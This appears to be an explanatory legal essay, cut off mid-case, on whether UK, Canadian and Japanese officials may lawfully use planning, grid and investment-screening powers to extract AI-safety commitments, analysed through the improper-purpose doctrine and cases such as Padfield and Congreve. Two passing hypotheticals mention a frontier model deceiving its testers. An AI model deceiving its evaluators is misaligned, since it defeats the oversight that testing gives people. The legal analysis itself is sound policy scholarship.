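# Using planning, energy and investment powers for AI safety: the improper-purpose doctrine in the UK, Canada and Japan

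## Statutory powers, their purposes and the AI-safety aims at issue

A statutory power is authority that an Act gives to a minister, regulator or local council to change other people's legal position, for example by granting or refusing permission for a building, licensing a power station or blocking the sale of a company. Improper purpose is the use of such a power for an aim that the statute, properly read, does not serve. Courts in the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan developed the doctrine in disputes over matters such as milk prices, a restaurant's liquor licence and a bathhouse. All three countries' courts can strike down a decision on this ground, although their reasoning differs.

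A government may want safety promises from companies that train advanced AI but have no law that lets it demand them. It still controls things those companies need, such as building land, electricity and clearance for foreign investment. No court appears to have decided whether a government may use that control to obtain those promises, so any answer has to come from statutes and cases about other matters.

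### Why a wide discretion still has limits

Private people may do whatever the law does not forbid. Officials are in the opposite position when they interfere with somebody's rights: an official who wants to stop a company building on its own land has to point to a provision that allows it. (Ministers can do a good deal without any statute, as anyone can. They can hold meetings, make speeches and ask companies for favours. A request needs no power behind it, but a refusal of planning permission does.)

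Lawyers call an action ultra vires ("beyond the powers") when it falls outside the limits of the power relied on. Sometimes the words of the Act plainly do not cover the action. In 1921 an English judge ruled against the borough of Fulham, which had set up a laundry that washed residents' clothes for them. The council no doubt thought the service useful, but it only had power to provide wash-houses where residents could wash their own clothes.

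Most modern statutes give officials a discretion. A minister "may" grant consent, or may attach "such conditions as he thinks fit". Courts do not read such words literally, as permitting a refusal for any reason. A legislature grants a power to deal with a particular problem, and an official who could use it for any other purpose would in effect be making law without the legislature. Under what British judges call the Padfield principle, after a House of Lords decision of 1968, officials must use a discretion to promote the policy and objects of the Act that confers it.

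The more general an Act's wording and the more political its subject, the more aims a court is likely to accept as ones the Act can serve. Every discretion still has limits, but people can reasonably disagree about where they lie. Whether these powers can be used for AI safety depends largely on how that disagreement is resolved.

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public decision was lawful. It does not decide whether a data centre is a good idea or whether the government is right to worry about AI. A company that wins does not necessarily get its permit. The court usually sets the decision aside and the same public body decides again. That body may reach the same answer for lawful reasons.

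### Improper purpose and its neighbours

Improper purpose is closely related to several other grounds of challenge, but one everyday example can distinguish them. Suppose a council has the power to license taxi drivers so that passengers will be safe.

A council that wants a taxi driver's land for a new road acts for an improper purpose if it refuses to renew his licence until he sells. Even if the road is badly needed, Parliament did not create taxi licensing to help councils acquire land for roads.

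Taking an irrelevant consideration into account is a flaw in the decision-maker's reasoning rather than in their aim. For example, a licensing officer may be honestly trying to work out whether passengers will be safe, but count it against a driver that his brother owes council tax. The decision can also be challenged if the officer overlooks a relevant consideration, meaning a matter that the statute requires or allows the decision-maker to take into account, such as the driver's drink-driving conviction.

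Irrationality concerns the result. A driver might work for thirty years without a complaint, then be banned for life by the council because he returned a form one day late. The council has pursued the right aim and considered a matter within its remit, but no sensible authority could reach that decision.

Bad faith means dishonesty. A councillor acts in bad faith if she knows the driver is fit but votes to refuse him because she owns a share of a rival firm.

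Claimants often plead several of these grounds together, since an official who pursues an aim outside the statute will usually have weighed a matter outside it too. But an official can act for an improper purpose without being dishonest or foolish. A minister might sincerely believe, on good evidence, that the most capable AI models are dangerous, use a planning power to reduce the danger, and still lose in court because the statute does not serve that aim. Even where AI safety could not be the reason for using a power, it might be a relevant consideration, which the official may weigh alongside the aims the Act does serve. How far a statute allows that depends on its wording and context.

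### A 300 MW data centre

Suppose a company headquartered abroad wants to build a 300-megawatt data centre in the UK, Canada or Japan to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. At full load, the data centre would use about as much electricity as a million British homes.

The host government is worried about what the company will make inside the building, but has no particular objection to the building itself. It wants AI-safety commitments, which are promises by the company about the models it trains or runs. The company would let outside experts test its models, report serious incidents promptly, and shut a model down if the government ordered it to.

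No AI statute in the host country compels any of this, so officials turn to their powers over things the company needs. These include planning permission for the site and a connection to the electricity grid. Because the investor is foreign, the company may also need clearance under an investment-screening law, which lets a government vet foreign investments and takeovers, often for national security risks. Officials could refuse the permission, hold back the connection, or clear the investment only on condition that the company signs.

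Each of these would be a repurposed power, meaning one enacted for one aim and later used for another. Such a use may still be lawful, because a court might find that the new aim falls within the statute. That seems more likely for a law about national security than for one about building heights.

These powers fit AI-safety aims awkwardly, because the government is worried about models, while the powers apply to land, cables and shareholdings. A company can train a model on one site and run it from servers in another country, where an order to shut down the original site would not affect it. Government lawyers defending a refusal would have to explain how the particular site is connected to the danger, and the explanation would have to fit the Act they were relying on. A government has the most leverage before construction starts, when the company still needs approval from several public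 bodies, so officials may feel pressure to act before the legislature has addressed AI safety.

### The state of AI legislation in December 2026

In Britain the temptation arises because ministers describe the risk as serious but have limited power to make anyone address it. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of House of Commons committees. The official transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (Liaison Committee, 2026), records him reading from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham then proposed four principles, including the ability to intervene when an AI system goes wrong, rapid incident reporting by developers,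 and checks by independent experts, possibly working inside the companies. These are nearly the same as the commitments in the 300 MW example.

The domestic measures the Prime Minister proposed were much milder. He asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Neither step needs a statute, and a company may decline. Some may not want to, because *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports him saying that people in the AI laboratories had themselves told him intervention was needed.

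The UK is not close to passing a dedicated AI Act. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has set no timetable for a bill. Asked about one at the November hearing, Burnham indicated that agreement on international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). He has in mind a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, due at a summit in November 2027, but he accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. Without an AI Act, an official who wanted to do so might well look to existing statutes.

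Two parliamentary committees had by then identified gaps in the law. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which described the existing law as "patchy and confused". The accompanying notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), says that regulators cannot test an AI system before its release or prevent the release of one that poses unacceptable risks, and that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power.

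*Guardrails for growth* (2026), the November report of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Liam Byrne chairs, came closer still to the facts of the example. It listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of statutory access to models, of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee found that voluntary cooperation had made the institute's work possible but did not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagreed about a model's safety. It also observed that firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. That may be the best practical argument for looking to data centres, since a developer in California that can ignore a British minister still needs British permission to build in Britain.

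The government has said that existing regulators can handle most AI regulation. Lord Wood of Anfield told the House of Lords in a written reply of 28 September that the UK's approach is to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This suits a bank or hospital that buys an AI product, but it offers much less where a company is only training a model, as at the 300 MW site. Five days earlier, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had left more room for other measures, writing to Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). He did not mention planning, electricity or investment powers, and it would be a stretch to read the phrase as a plan to use them.

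The pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under cyber-security rules and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office. This duty differs from the incident reporting in the example, which concerns a model deceiving its testers rather than an attack on the data centre that houses it. Business Quarter noted that the bill contains mechanisms for adding further requirements, though Burnham conceded that it does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

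Canada came closer to having these powers. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to notify a minister of material harm. The minister could have ordered an independent audit after a suspected breach, or ordered a system out of use if it posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The proposed Act was aimed more at systems in use than at models in training, but it overlaps considerably with the example. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025.

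Its nearest successors deal with other matters. In September 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, promoted a planned Canadian Digital Safety Commission, which would oversee private-sector privacy and carry out a new Safe Social Media Act. As McLauchlan (2026) reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, the commission would be able to issue binding orders and penalties of up to $10 million or three percent of global revenue, but the legislation had not yet passed. The mandate McLauchlan describes would not compel a company to open a model to outside testing. For data centres, the federal government had published a framework that asks companies to follow responsible development guidelines but does not require them to. Solomon added that provincial regulators could make rules with "more legislative teeth". Provinces control land-use planning and most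 of the electricity system, so his remark points to the powers in the example, though he may have been thinking of local effects rather than model safety. On AI risk itself, the Canadian government, like the UK government, is looking for an international response. In December Solomon and the Prime Minister, Mark Carney, were promoting a "global technology stability board", according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*.

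Japan is the only one of the three countries with a dedicated AI statute. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 mainly encourages research and use. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the Prime Minister, provides for a national plan, and lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give businesses guidance and advice. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so. An operator that refused to let outsiders test its models would face no fine under the Act, and officials could not use it to order a shutdown. Officials could still make non-binding requests, which Japanese lawyers call administrative guidance, but Japanese law does not allow them to enforce such a request by threatening to use an unrelated power.

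## How British courts work out what a power is for

British Acts of Parliament seldom state what each power is for. Before deciding whether a minister used a power for an improper purpose, a judge must work out its proper purpose, mainly from the wording of the Act and the circumstances in which Parliament passed it. Judges treat this as a question of law, so the minister's view of the purpose carries no special weight. Judges using this method can disagree, and in each of the two leading modern cases one higher court reversed another.

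### Padfield and the price of milk

The Padfield principle comes from *Padfield and Others v. Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. From 1933, dairy farmers in England and Wales had to sell their milk to a Milk Marketing Board, which paid a different price in each of eleven regions. Farmers in the south-east received the most because their milk had the shortest journey to the towns. But the Board had fixed the price differences many years earlier, when transport was much cheaper. South-eastern farmers got 1.19 pence a gallon more than those in the far west, and thought the difference should be about 3.5 pence.

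They had little hope of persuading the Board, because it had a fixed sum to distribute each year and most of its members represented regions that would lose money if the south-east got a better price. They could instead complain under the Agricultural Marketing Act 1958, which provided for a committee of investigation to consider a complaint about the scheme "if the Minister in any case so directs". If the committee found that the Board was harming the complainants and acting against the public interest, the minister could order the Board to fix the problem, amend the scheme or revoke it.

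Three south-eastern producers complained formally in January 1965, and the minister refused to refer their complaint to the committee. In letters sent before and after the complaint, his officials said that it raised wide issues affecting other regions, and that the farmers ought to settle the matter through the scheme's own "democratic machinery". They also said that if the committee upheld the complaint, people would expect the minister to act on its report. One official wrote that, in any case, the minister had an "unfettered discretion" in deciding whether to refer it.

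Lord Reid, who gave the leading speech, thought the minister could refuse to refer some complaints, such as a frivolous one or one that the committee had already rejected in substance. But he did not accept that the minister could refuse any complaint he liked just because he did not have to refer them all. The minister had to use his discretion to serve the Act's policy and objects, and the court had to determine those by reading the Act as a whole.

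Lord Reid worked out the purpose by asking why Parliament had provided for a committee at all. When Parliament first passed these provisions in 1931, it was unusual to make people sell their goods in a way they objected to. Anyone could foresee that some producers would lose money, and that a majority in control of a scheme might use it against the minority. The complaints procedure was a safeguard against this. Given that purpose, the minister's reasons looked poor. A complaint could hardly be too wide for a procedure that might end in the revocation of the whole scheme. The industry did govern itself, as the minister said, but the Act made him responsible for stepping in when it acted against the public interest. Avoiding the embarrassment of a report in the farmers' favour would "plainly be a bad reason".

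The minister's lawyers also argued that he need not have given reasons, and that without reasons a court could not question his decision. Lord Reid disagreed. He said the court could intervene if the circumstances showed that a refusal frustrated the Act, whether or not the minister had given reasons.

Lord Morris dissented, and his objection to this way of reading statutes still has some force. Parliament had written "if" in this provision, although elsewhere in the same Act it had written that the minister "shall" do things. It could easily have imposed a duty to refer serious complaints but did not. The majority had to infer the limit from the design of the scheme, because no words in the Act set it out.

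The farmers won by four to one, but the order only required the minister to reconsider their complaint according to law. Eight days later the minister, Fred Peart, told the Commons that he was directing the committee to investigate it (Hansard, 1968). The committee upheld the complaint, but the government declined to act on its report. Lord Reid's reasoning had allowed for this, because he had said that a minister who thought other public interests outweighed justice to the complainants would be bound to refuse them, and would answer for that decision to Parliament rather than the courts.

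### From the words of the power to the debates in Parliament

The purpose of the power in Padfield was fairly easy to identify because a complaints procedure has an obvious use. In Spath Holme, decided in 2000, the House of Lords had more difficulty identifying the purpose of a power to limit rents. The judges considered nearly every kind of evidence that a British court will consider, and disagreed about some of it. Their speeches appear in Estates Gazette's *R v Secretary of State for the Environment, Transport and the Regions*.

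Many older tenancies had a "fair rent", which a rent officer set at the market level minus any part caused by a housing shortage. In some areas, notably London and the north-west, officers had kept these rents at about half the market level even where there was no shortage. When the Court of Appeal corrected the method in the 1990s, some tenants faced very large increases. Ministers responded in 1999 with an order capping the increases. A registered rent could rise by at most inflation plus 7.5 per cent at its first review, and inflation plus 5 per cent at later ones. Spath Holme Ltd, which owned a block of twelve flats, argued that ministers had no power to make the order.

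The judges began with the words of the power. Section 31 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 allowed a minister to make an order "restricting or preventing increases of rent for dwellings". A cap on rents plainly fits those words, but they do not specify when or why a minister may use the power.

They then looked at **the Act as a whole**. Its other provisions gave tenants the right to know who their landlord was, required rent books, and made landlords responsible for certain repairs. All of them protected tenants in some way, but Lord Bingham found no very specific scheme uniting them. A note beside section 31 described it as a "reserve power", which suggested only that ministers should not use it routinely.

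Lord Nicholls observed that a statute may expressly state the purpose of a power, and that a judge has to infer the purpose where it does not. Parliament does not usually include purpose clauses. Every Act has a long title, a sentence at its head describing its contents, but this is often too general to settle a dispute about purpose. *How to divine statutory purpose* (2020), a barrister's post on the UK Human Rights Blog, suggests borrowing recitals from European Union directives, where they explain at the outset what a measure is about. The post concedes that recitals can run on for pages and obscure the ambiguities.

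Judges may also consult a provision's **legislative history**, including earlier versions, government white papers and the reports of official commissions, to learn what problem Parliament was dealing with. Lord Nicholls cautioned that courts should be slow to let outside material displace an otherwise clear meaning, because people should be able to rely on what an Act says. Courts are also reluctant to look behind a consolidation Act, which gathers existing provisions into one place so that people don't have to search for them. The 1985 Act was a consolidation Act, as is the main planning Act for England and Wales, passed in 1990.

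The landlord, Spath Holme, drew its best argument from the history of section 31. The section reproduced a power in a housing Act of 1975, which had replaced one in the Counter-Inflation Act 1973, passed when rising prices were a national emergency. Spath Holme argued that the power therefore existed to fight inflation, and that ministers in 1999 were pursuing a different aim, to spare certain tenants hardship. The Court of Appeal agreed and quashed the order.

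The House of Lords restored the order. Lord Bingham accepted that Parliament wanted the 1975 power partly to combat inflation, but not that this was its only purpose. The Acts of 1972 and 1973 dealt only with inflation, and their powers expired after a fixed period. The 1975 Act changed the law on rents and subsidies in several ways that generally helped tenants. Its long title did not mention inflation, and the power had no expiry date. He thought it was a mistake to assume that the section could address only the one identifiable problem, since drafters who learn of one problem often deal with related ones at the same time.

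The landlord also relied on two presumptions. Courts read a power narrowly if it lets ministers alter Acts of Parliament, and they expect clear words before the state takes away property rights without compensation. Lord Bingham accepted both, but said they matter only when there is real doubt about what a provision means, and he had none in this case. A data-centre company resisting AI-safety conditions might have more success with these arguments, because few provisions describe such conditions as plainly as section 31 described a limit on rents.

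Courts turn last, and least often, to **the debates in Parliament**. Until the early 1990s, British judges refused to consult them when interpreting an Act. In Pepper v Hart, a tax case, the House of Lords allowed it on three conditions: the Act is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd result; the statement relied on comes from a minister or whoever else promoted the bill; and that statement is clear.

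Both sides in Spath Holme quoted ministers from the debates of 1974 and 1975. One minister had spoken of "a reserve power of a general counter-inflationary nature", and another had told MPs that "the use of a reserve power cannot be anticipated". Lord Bingham thought such material was hardly ever useful in a dispute about the scope of a power, because a minister in a debate is explaining how the government expects to use the power, not trying to define its legal limits or bind a later government. He thought only a categorical assurance that ministers would not use the power in a particular way could properly count. Lord Nicholls saw no rational basis for treating ministers' statements differently when they concerned a power's purpose rather than the meaning of a phrase, though he found these statements unclear. Lord Cooke was glad to have read the debates and thought they supported the ministers.

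Law Gazette's *Landlord and tenant*, a short summary of the ruling, records that the five judges also disagreed about whether they should have looked at the earlier statute. Lord Hope doubted that they should have, and Lord Hutton thought they should not have.

The parliamentary record is unlikely to help either side much in a case about AI. Nobody debating planning or electricity law in 1989 or 1990 was thinking about frontier models, and not mentioning something is far from giving a categorical assurance about it. A minister's statement in 2026 cannot show what Parliament intended decades earlier. It can show what the minister intends, which may hurt the government's case if a court has already decided that the Act serves some other aim.

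Lord Cooke also remarked that the court was choosing between a power to be fair as between landlords and tenants and a power to fight inflation, not between a limited power and an unlimited one. His point applies to most disputes of this kind, and much depends on how generally a judge describes the purpose. If planning powers exist to control the use of land, AI-safety commitments seem to fall outside them. If they exist to protect the public from whatever happens on the land, the commitments fit much better, but so does almost anything else a government might want, which gives a court good reason to be wary of the wider description.

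### The pensions case

In 2020 the Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords as the highest court in 2009, split three to two over the purpose of a statutory power. *R (on the application of Palestine Solidarity Campaign Ltd and another)* (UK Supreme Court, 2020) concerned the pension funds of about five million past and present local government workers in England and Wales. The Public Service Pensions Act 2013 let the Secretary of State make whatever provision for the pension scheme he "considers appropriate", including guidance on its "administration and management". Regulations made in 2016 required the local authorities that ran the funds to follow this guidance when writing an investment strategy. The strategy had to include a policy on how they took social, environmental and corporate governance considerations into account.

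The guidance allowed an authority to invest on ethical grounds if this posed no significant risk of financial harm to the fund and the authority had good reason to think that the members would agree. Both conditions came from the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law. But the guidance barred authorities from using pension policies for boycotts, divestment or sanctions against foreign nations or UK defence industries, unless the government had imposed restrictions of its own. It also barred policies "contrary to UK foreign policy or UK defence policy". A fund could refuse on principle to hold tobacco shares, but apparently not shares in an arms manufacturer, even if its members objected equally to both.

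Lord Wilson, with whom Lady Hale agreed, started from the wording, as the judges had in Spath Holme. He reasoned that a power to do whatever a minister considers appropriate could not be as broad as it sounded, so he looked at the matters listed in the Act's third schedule, then the regulations, and then the unchallenged parts of the guidance. He took words in all three, such as "administration", "management", "strategy" and "how", to indicate that the power concerned procedures and strategy for running a fund. He concluded that a power to direct how administrators should approach ethical investment did not include a power to direct what they should not invest in, and he described the disputed passages as "an attempt to enforce the government's foreign and defence policies".

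Lord Wilson suspected that a misunderstanding had emboldened the Secretary of State. The government's lawyers had described the administrators as part of the machinery of the state and the funds as public money. Lord Wilson said that the administrators were more like trustees, and that the money belonged to the employees, who had earned it by their work.

The distinction between how and what may be hard to maintain in practice, since a rule about how to weigh an ethical objection will often determine what a fund can buy. Lord Carnwath, whose vote made the majority, did not think that guidance had to be confined to procedure, and he doubted whether "pensions purposes" was a helpful phrase. He objected that the law had given these choices to the local authorities and the Secretary of State was trying to make them himself. That reasoning is easier to apply to AI than the how/what distinction.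 If an Act leaves a decision to an independent regulator, a minister who used guidance to impose the government's AI policy on that regulator would face the same objection. The objection would matter less where the Act gives the decision to the minister.

Lady Arden and Lord Sales made a serious argument in dissent. The 2013 Act followed a review by Lord Hutton, who found that the cost of public pensions fell unfairly on employees, employers and taxpayers, and recommended better governance as well as cheaper schemes. Statute guarantees the benefits, so if a fund runs short the council has to make up the difference, and taxpayers may bear the cost. In their view, Parliament passed the Act to balance members' interests against the public's, and gave ministers broad powers because much of the detail had yet to be settled.

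The guidance also restricted only decisions that would make no material financial difference to members. A fund that boycotts a country in those circumstances is expressing a political opinion. The funds together held about £287 billion, and the dissenters thought people might easily mistake such a boycott for the position of the British state. Central government is responsible for foreign relations, and the dissenters saw no reason to think Parliament had overlooked this when it legislated for public pensions.

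Some of their other arguments were weaker. They relied on the Act's long title, which refers to public service pension schemes "and for connected purposes", and called it a very wide formulation. The wording is wide, but so many British Acts end their long titles this way that it is little evidence of what this one is for. The main argument also has a gap. Even if the Act protects the public's interest in how pension schemes are run, it does not follow that it protects every public interest that a pension scheme might affect. The UK Human Rights Blog made a similar point, agreeing that foreign affairs belong to central government but saying that this "begs the pension question".

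The dissenters were no more deferential than the majority about who decides what an Act means. They said that a minister who misreads a statute in good faith still acts unlawfully, and contrasted British law with the Chevron doctrine in the United States, under which judges accepted a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was a permissible one. (The US Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024.)

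The result was very close. The High Court ruled for the campaigners in 2017, and a unanimous Court of Appeal ruled for the government in 2018. The campaigners won the final appeal, although by the blog's count only four of the nine judges across the three courts sided with them. Parliament responded with new legislation in 2022.

### Why the rent cap survived and the guidance did not

The results are better explained by how closely each use of the power matched the Act's wording than by the breadth of that wording, since both powers were broad. The ministers in Spath Holme did exactly what section 31 described. Only their reason was in dispute, and hardship caused by rising rents is an ordinary concern of landlord and tenant law. The landlord had to use history to argue that the power was narrower than it looked, whereas the government in the pensions case needed its power to be wider. The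 pensions Act did not mention foreign policy or defence, and the Secretary of State was trying to bring them in through a phrase about running a pension scheme.

The cases also differ in who was supposed to decide. Section 31 left the decision to ministers, whereas the 2016 regulations left investment policy to local authorities. The guidance described the new regime as one with "less central prescription", which made it hard to present a ban on certain ethical choices as part of that regime.

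The distinction the government drew also weakened its case. Sir Ross Cranston, the High Court judge whose order the Supreme Court restored, noted that an authority could act on an ethical objection about public health, the environment or the treatment of workers, but not on one about foreign affairs or defence. The effect on the pension fund might be the same in each case, so pensions could not explain the distinction. Lord Carnwath agreed that this was a logical flaw. The government's evidence suggested that the ban's purpose lay outside pensions, since a senior official had explained that it was meant to stop local boycotts undermining national policy. The official also argued that keeping non-pension considerations out of investment decisions was itself a pensions purpose. If the court had accepted that, it might have had to apply the separate rules on mixed purposes.

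Sir Ross's comparison would be uncomfortable for a government in the 300 MW example. Suppose two companies apply to build data centres on neighbouring sites, with the same height, noise, water use and electricity demand. One will store photographs and the other will train frontier models. If officials approve the first but refuse the second until its owner signs AI-safety commitments, a judge is likely to ask what in the Act justifies the difference. The government would struggle to find an answer in a statute about land or cables.

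### Old Acts and new technology

Parliament passed much of the law on planning and electricity before frontier models existed, but that alone does not prevent officials from applying it to them. Judges treat most Acts as "always speaking", which means they apply the words to the world as it is now, including things invented since the Act was passed. Lord Steyn stated this rule in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, a 2003 case about cloning. According to the case summary, he made an exception for the unusual Act that deals only with a particular problem.

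The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create a human embryo outside the body without a licence from a specialist authority. It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Cell nuclear replacement, the technique that produced Dolly the sheep, replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of another cell and does not involve fertilisation. Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued that the authority therefore had no power to license the technique for human embryos.

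Quintavalle won in the High Court in November 2001. Mr Justice Crane held that a clone was not an embryo within the meaning of the Act, as *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* records. This was a strange result for an anti-abortion group, because it meant that nobody needed a licence to make cloned embryos. Eleven days after the ruling, the government told the House of Lords that, on legal advice, it had read the Act as requiring a licence however the embryo was created (Hansard, 2001).

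The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, and in 2003 the House of Lords agreed that the Act applied. Lord Bingham described the court's task as giving effect to Parliament's purpose "within the permissible bounds of interpretation", as quoted in e-lawresources' *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle*. Parliament had wanted to control the creation of live human embryos outside the body. He thought it had mentioned fertilisation because it did not know in 1990 that there was any other way to create one. For example, he said, a court cannot apply an old Act about dogs to cats, but it can apply the Act to an animal that people now regard as a dog but did not when the Act was passed.

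A commentary published by the Progress Educational Trust, *shoddy judgement from law lords*, disputed the premise about what Parliament knew. It pointed out that cell nuclear replacement appears in the Warnock Report of 1984, before the Act. If Parliament knew about the technique, it may have chosen fertilisation as the dividing line on purpose. This is a fair criticism of Lord Bingham's history, but it weakens the result less. On that reading, Parliament chose to regulate one kind of human embryo strictly and leave another entirely uncontrolled, and it is hard to see why it would have wanted that.

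*Quintavalle and the purposive approach* (Howells, 2010) explains that the judges also considered an earlier dissent by Lord Wilberforce. It came in a 1981 case about whether nurses could lawfully take part in a method of abortion that was unknown when Parliament passed the abortion law. Lord Wilberforce thought that an Act could cover new facts if they were of the same kind as those its policy addressed, but that judges could not fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done if it had thought about the matter. So a government could not defend using a planning power by arguing that MPs in 1990 would have wanted to control frontier models if they had known about them.

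The always-speaking rule would bring a data centre within an old planning Act, because a data centre is a building. It would not settle whether officials may use the Act to obtain promises about the AI models. In Quintavalle, the technique was new but the aim of the licensing scheme stayed the same. Similarly, in the earlier taxi example, a licensing Act written for petrol cabs can apply to an electric one because the passengers still need to be safe, but the council still cannot refuse the licence in order to obtain the driver's land.

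The line is harder to draw when an Act states its purpose broadly. Suppose Parliament has given officials a power to keep the electricity grid stable, and a data centre can upset the grid by dropping 300 MW of demand within seconds. Officials could use the power against the data centre because the Act was meant to prevent this kind of danger, even though the machinery is new. Similarly, a model that helped people make weapons might be a new sort of threat to national security. But if officials used the grid-stability power because they feared that a model would deceive its testers, they would be pursuing a different aim, and the always-speaking rule would not help them.

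## Mixed motives, pressure on companies and proof of the real purpose

Once a court has decided what a power is for, it has to find out what the official used it for. This is simple if a minister admits to a single aim outside the Act, but ministers usually have more than one. In the 300 MW example, a minister might genuinely worry about the local water supply and also want the company to let outsiders test its models. British judges have used several tests for decisions with mixed motives, and the choice of test can determine who wins.

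### Lavatories, a subway and an advertising campaign

In *Westminster Corporation v London and North Western Railway* (1905), Westminster's council had a statutory power to provide public lavatories, and built some under Parliament Street. It connected them to both pavements by stairs and a passage, which people could also use to cross beneath the traffic. The railway company, which owned property beside one of the entrances, argued that the council had really wanted a subway, which this power did not cover. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the House of Lords reversed its decision.

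Lord Halsbury did not mind that people with no need of a lavatory would walk through the subway to avoid the carriageway. He accepted that it would be different if a council "fraudulently used" a power to make one kind of building in order to make another, according to the text of the judgment on judy.legal. Lord Macnaghten said the company had to show that the council built the subway under the pretence of providing lavatories that nobody needed there, not merely that the council expected people to use it to cross.

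Lawyers take two rules from the case. First, an unauthorised benefit does not invalidate a decision if the benefit is merely incidental to a lawful use of the power. Second, under the dominant purpose test, a decision with a lawful and an unlawful aim stands if the lawful aim was the main one. The trial judge had found that the lavatories were the council's primary object.

A stricter test comes from *Regina v Inner London Education Authority, ex parte Westminster City Council*, reported in 1986. The authority ran schools in inner London and opposed the government's plan to cap local taxes. It used its statutory power to publish information about local government to hire an advertising agency to explain how the cap would affect schools. Mr Justice Glidewell found that the authority wanted both to inform Londoners and to persuade them of its view, and that the statute authorised only the first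 purpose. He held that an unauthorised purpose makes a decision unlawful if it materially influenced the decision, even if there was also a lawful one. The authority lost, although it might have won under the dominant purpose test if its main aim had been to inform people.

Suppose an Act lets a minister refuse consent for a building that would take too much of a town's water. Her officials advise that the case is finely balanced. Water is her main concern, but the company's unwillingness to sign AI-safety commitments tips her towards refusal. The refusal passes the dominant purpose test but fails the material influence test. If she had already decided to refuse because of the water, and then remarked to a colleague that the company might now be more willing to discuss testing, the refusal would pass both tests. The possible AI-safety benefit would be incidental, like the crossing under Parliament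 Street.

Neither test is easy to apply. A judge cannot measure which of a minister's two aims mattered more, and the minister may not know herself. The material influence test avoids that problem but could invalidate too many decisions, since politicians nearly always hope that a decision will please somebody. That is presumably why the influence has to be material. *Jones v Swansea City Council* (1990) suggests a similar threshold, a "substantial influence" that need not be one of the major reasons. But the claim in that case was for misfeasance, the deliberate abuse of public office, and the House of Lords decided the appeal on its facts.

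A court may also let a decision stand if the bad purpose made no difference to it. In a 1985 case brought by the politician David Owen, a broadcasting complaints body had given several reasons for turning down a complaint. The court said it would not intervene over one bad reason if the body would have reached the same decision on the good ones. This could protect the decision of a minister whose engineers had told her that the town would run out of water. It would not help the minister whose case was finely balanced, because without the AI aim she might well have granted consent.

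British judges have used both the dominant purpose test and the material influence test, so a cautious government lawyer would assume that the stricter material influence test applies. Under that test, adding a legitimate argument about water would not be enough to protect a decision about AI.

### Congreve and the early television licences

The mixed-purpose tests are hardest for a government to pass when it uses a power to pressure a company, because the pressure shows that it wanted something other than the power's proper purpose. Three British cases resemble the AI example in this respect.

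In 1975 the Home Office announced that the price of a colour television licence would rise from £12 to £18 on 1 April. About 24,500 people renewed at the old price before their existing licences expired. The Home Office had told Post Office clerks to refuse these applications, but no law prevented anyone from making one. It then wrote to the buyers, threatening to revoke their licences unless they paid the other £6. The Act allowed the Home Secretary to revoke licences and set no express limits on that power.

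One of the buyers, a solicitor named Congreve, took the Home Office to court. The Court of Appeal held that the minister could not use his power to revoke licences as a way of raising money that Parliament had not authorised him to demand, according to Braintree District Council's *Congreve v Secretary of State for the Home Office* (2016). The decision was unanimous. Lord Denning stressed that the licence holders had done nothing wrong. *Congreve v Secretary of State for the Home Office* also quotes him as saying that the courts had a duty to correct a minister's misuse of power, however much the minister resented it. Two weeks later a peer asked that the people responsible, rather than the taxpayer, pay Congreve's costs, but Hansard (1975) records the minister's answer that the money would come from public funds.

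A government that threatened to withdraw a data centre's licence unless the owner signed AI-safety commitments would be in much the same position, but demanding promises instead of the £6. The comparison is weaker if the company is applying for a new licence, because Congreve already had a valid licence and had paid for it. The Padfield principle still applies to a new application, but the company could not complain that the government was taking back something it had already granted.

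### Wheeler and the rugby club

Leicester City Council opposed sporting links with apartheid South Africa. About a quarter of the city's people had African, Caribbean or Asian origins. In 1984 the England rugby team chose three players from Leicester's club for a tour of South Africa, and the council wanted the club to condemn the tour and press the players not to go. It asked the club a series of questions. The club said that it opposed apartheid but that its members were free to decide for themselves about the tour. The answers did not satisfy the council, which banned the club from a public recreation ground for a year.

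The council owned the ground and had statutory powers to manage it. It also relied on section 71 of the Race Relations Act 1976, which required councils to carry out their functions with due regard to the need for good race relations. The club lost in the High Court and again in the Court of Appeal, where one judge dissented (*In re Wheeler*), but won unanimously in the House of Lords.

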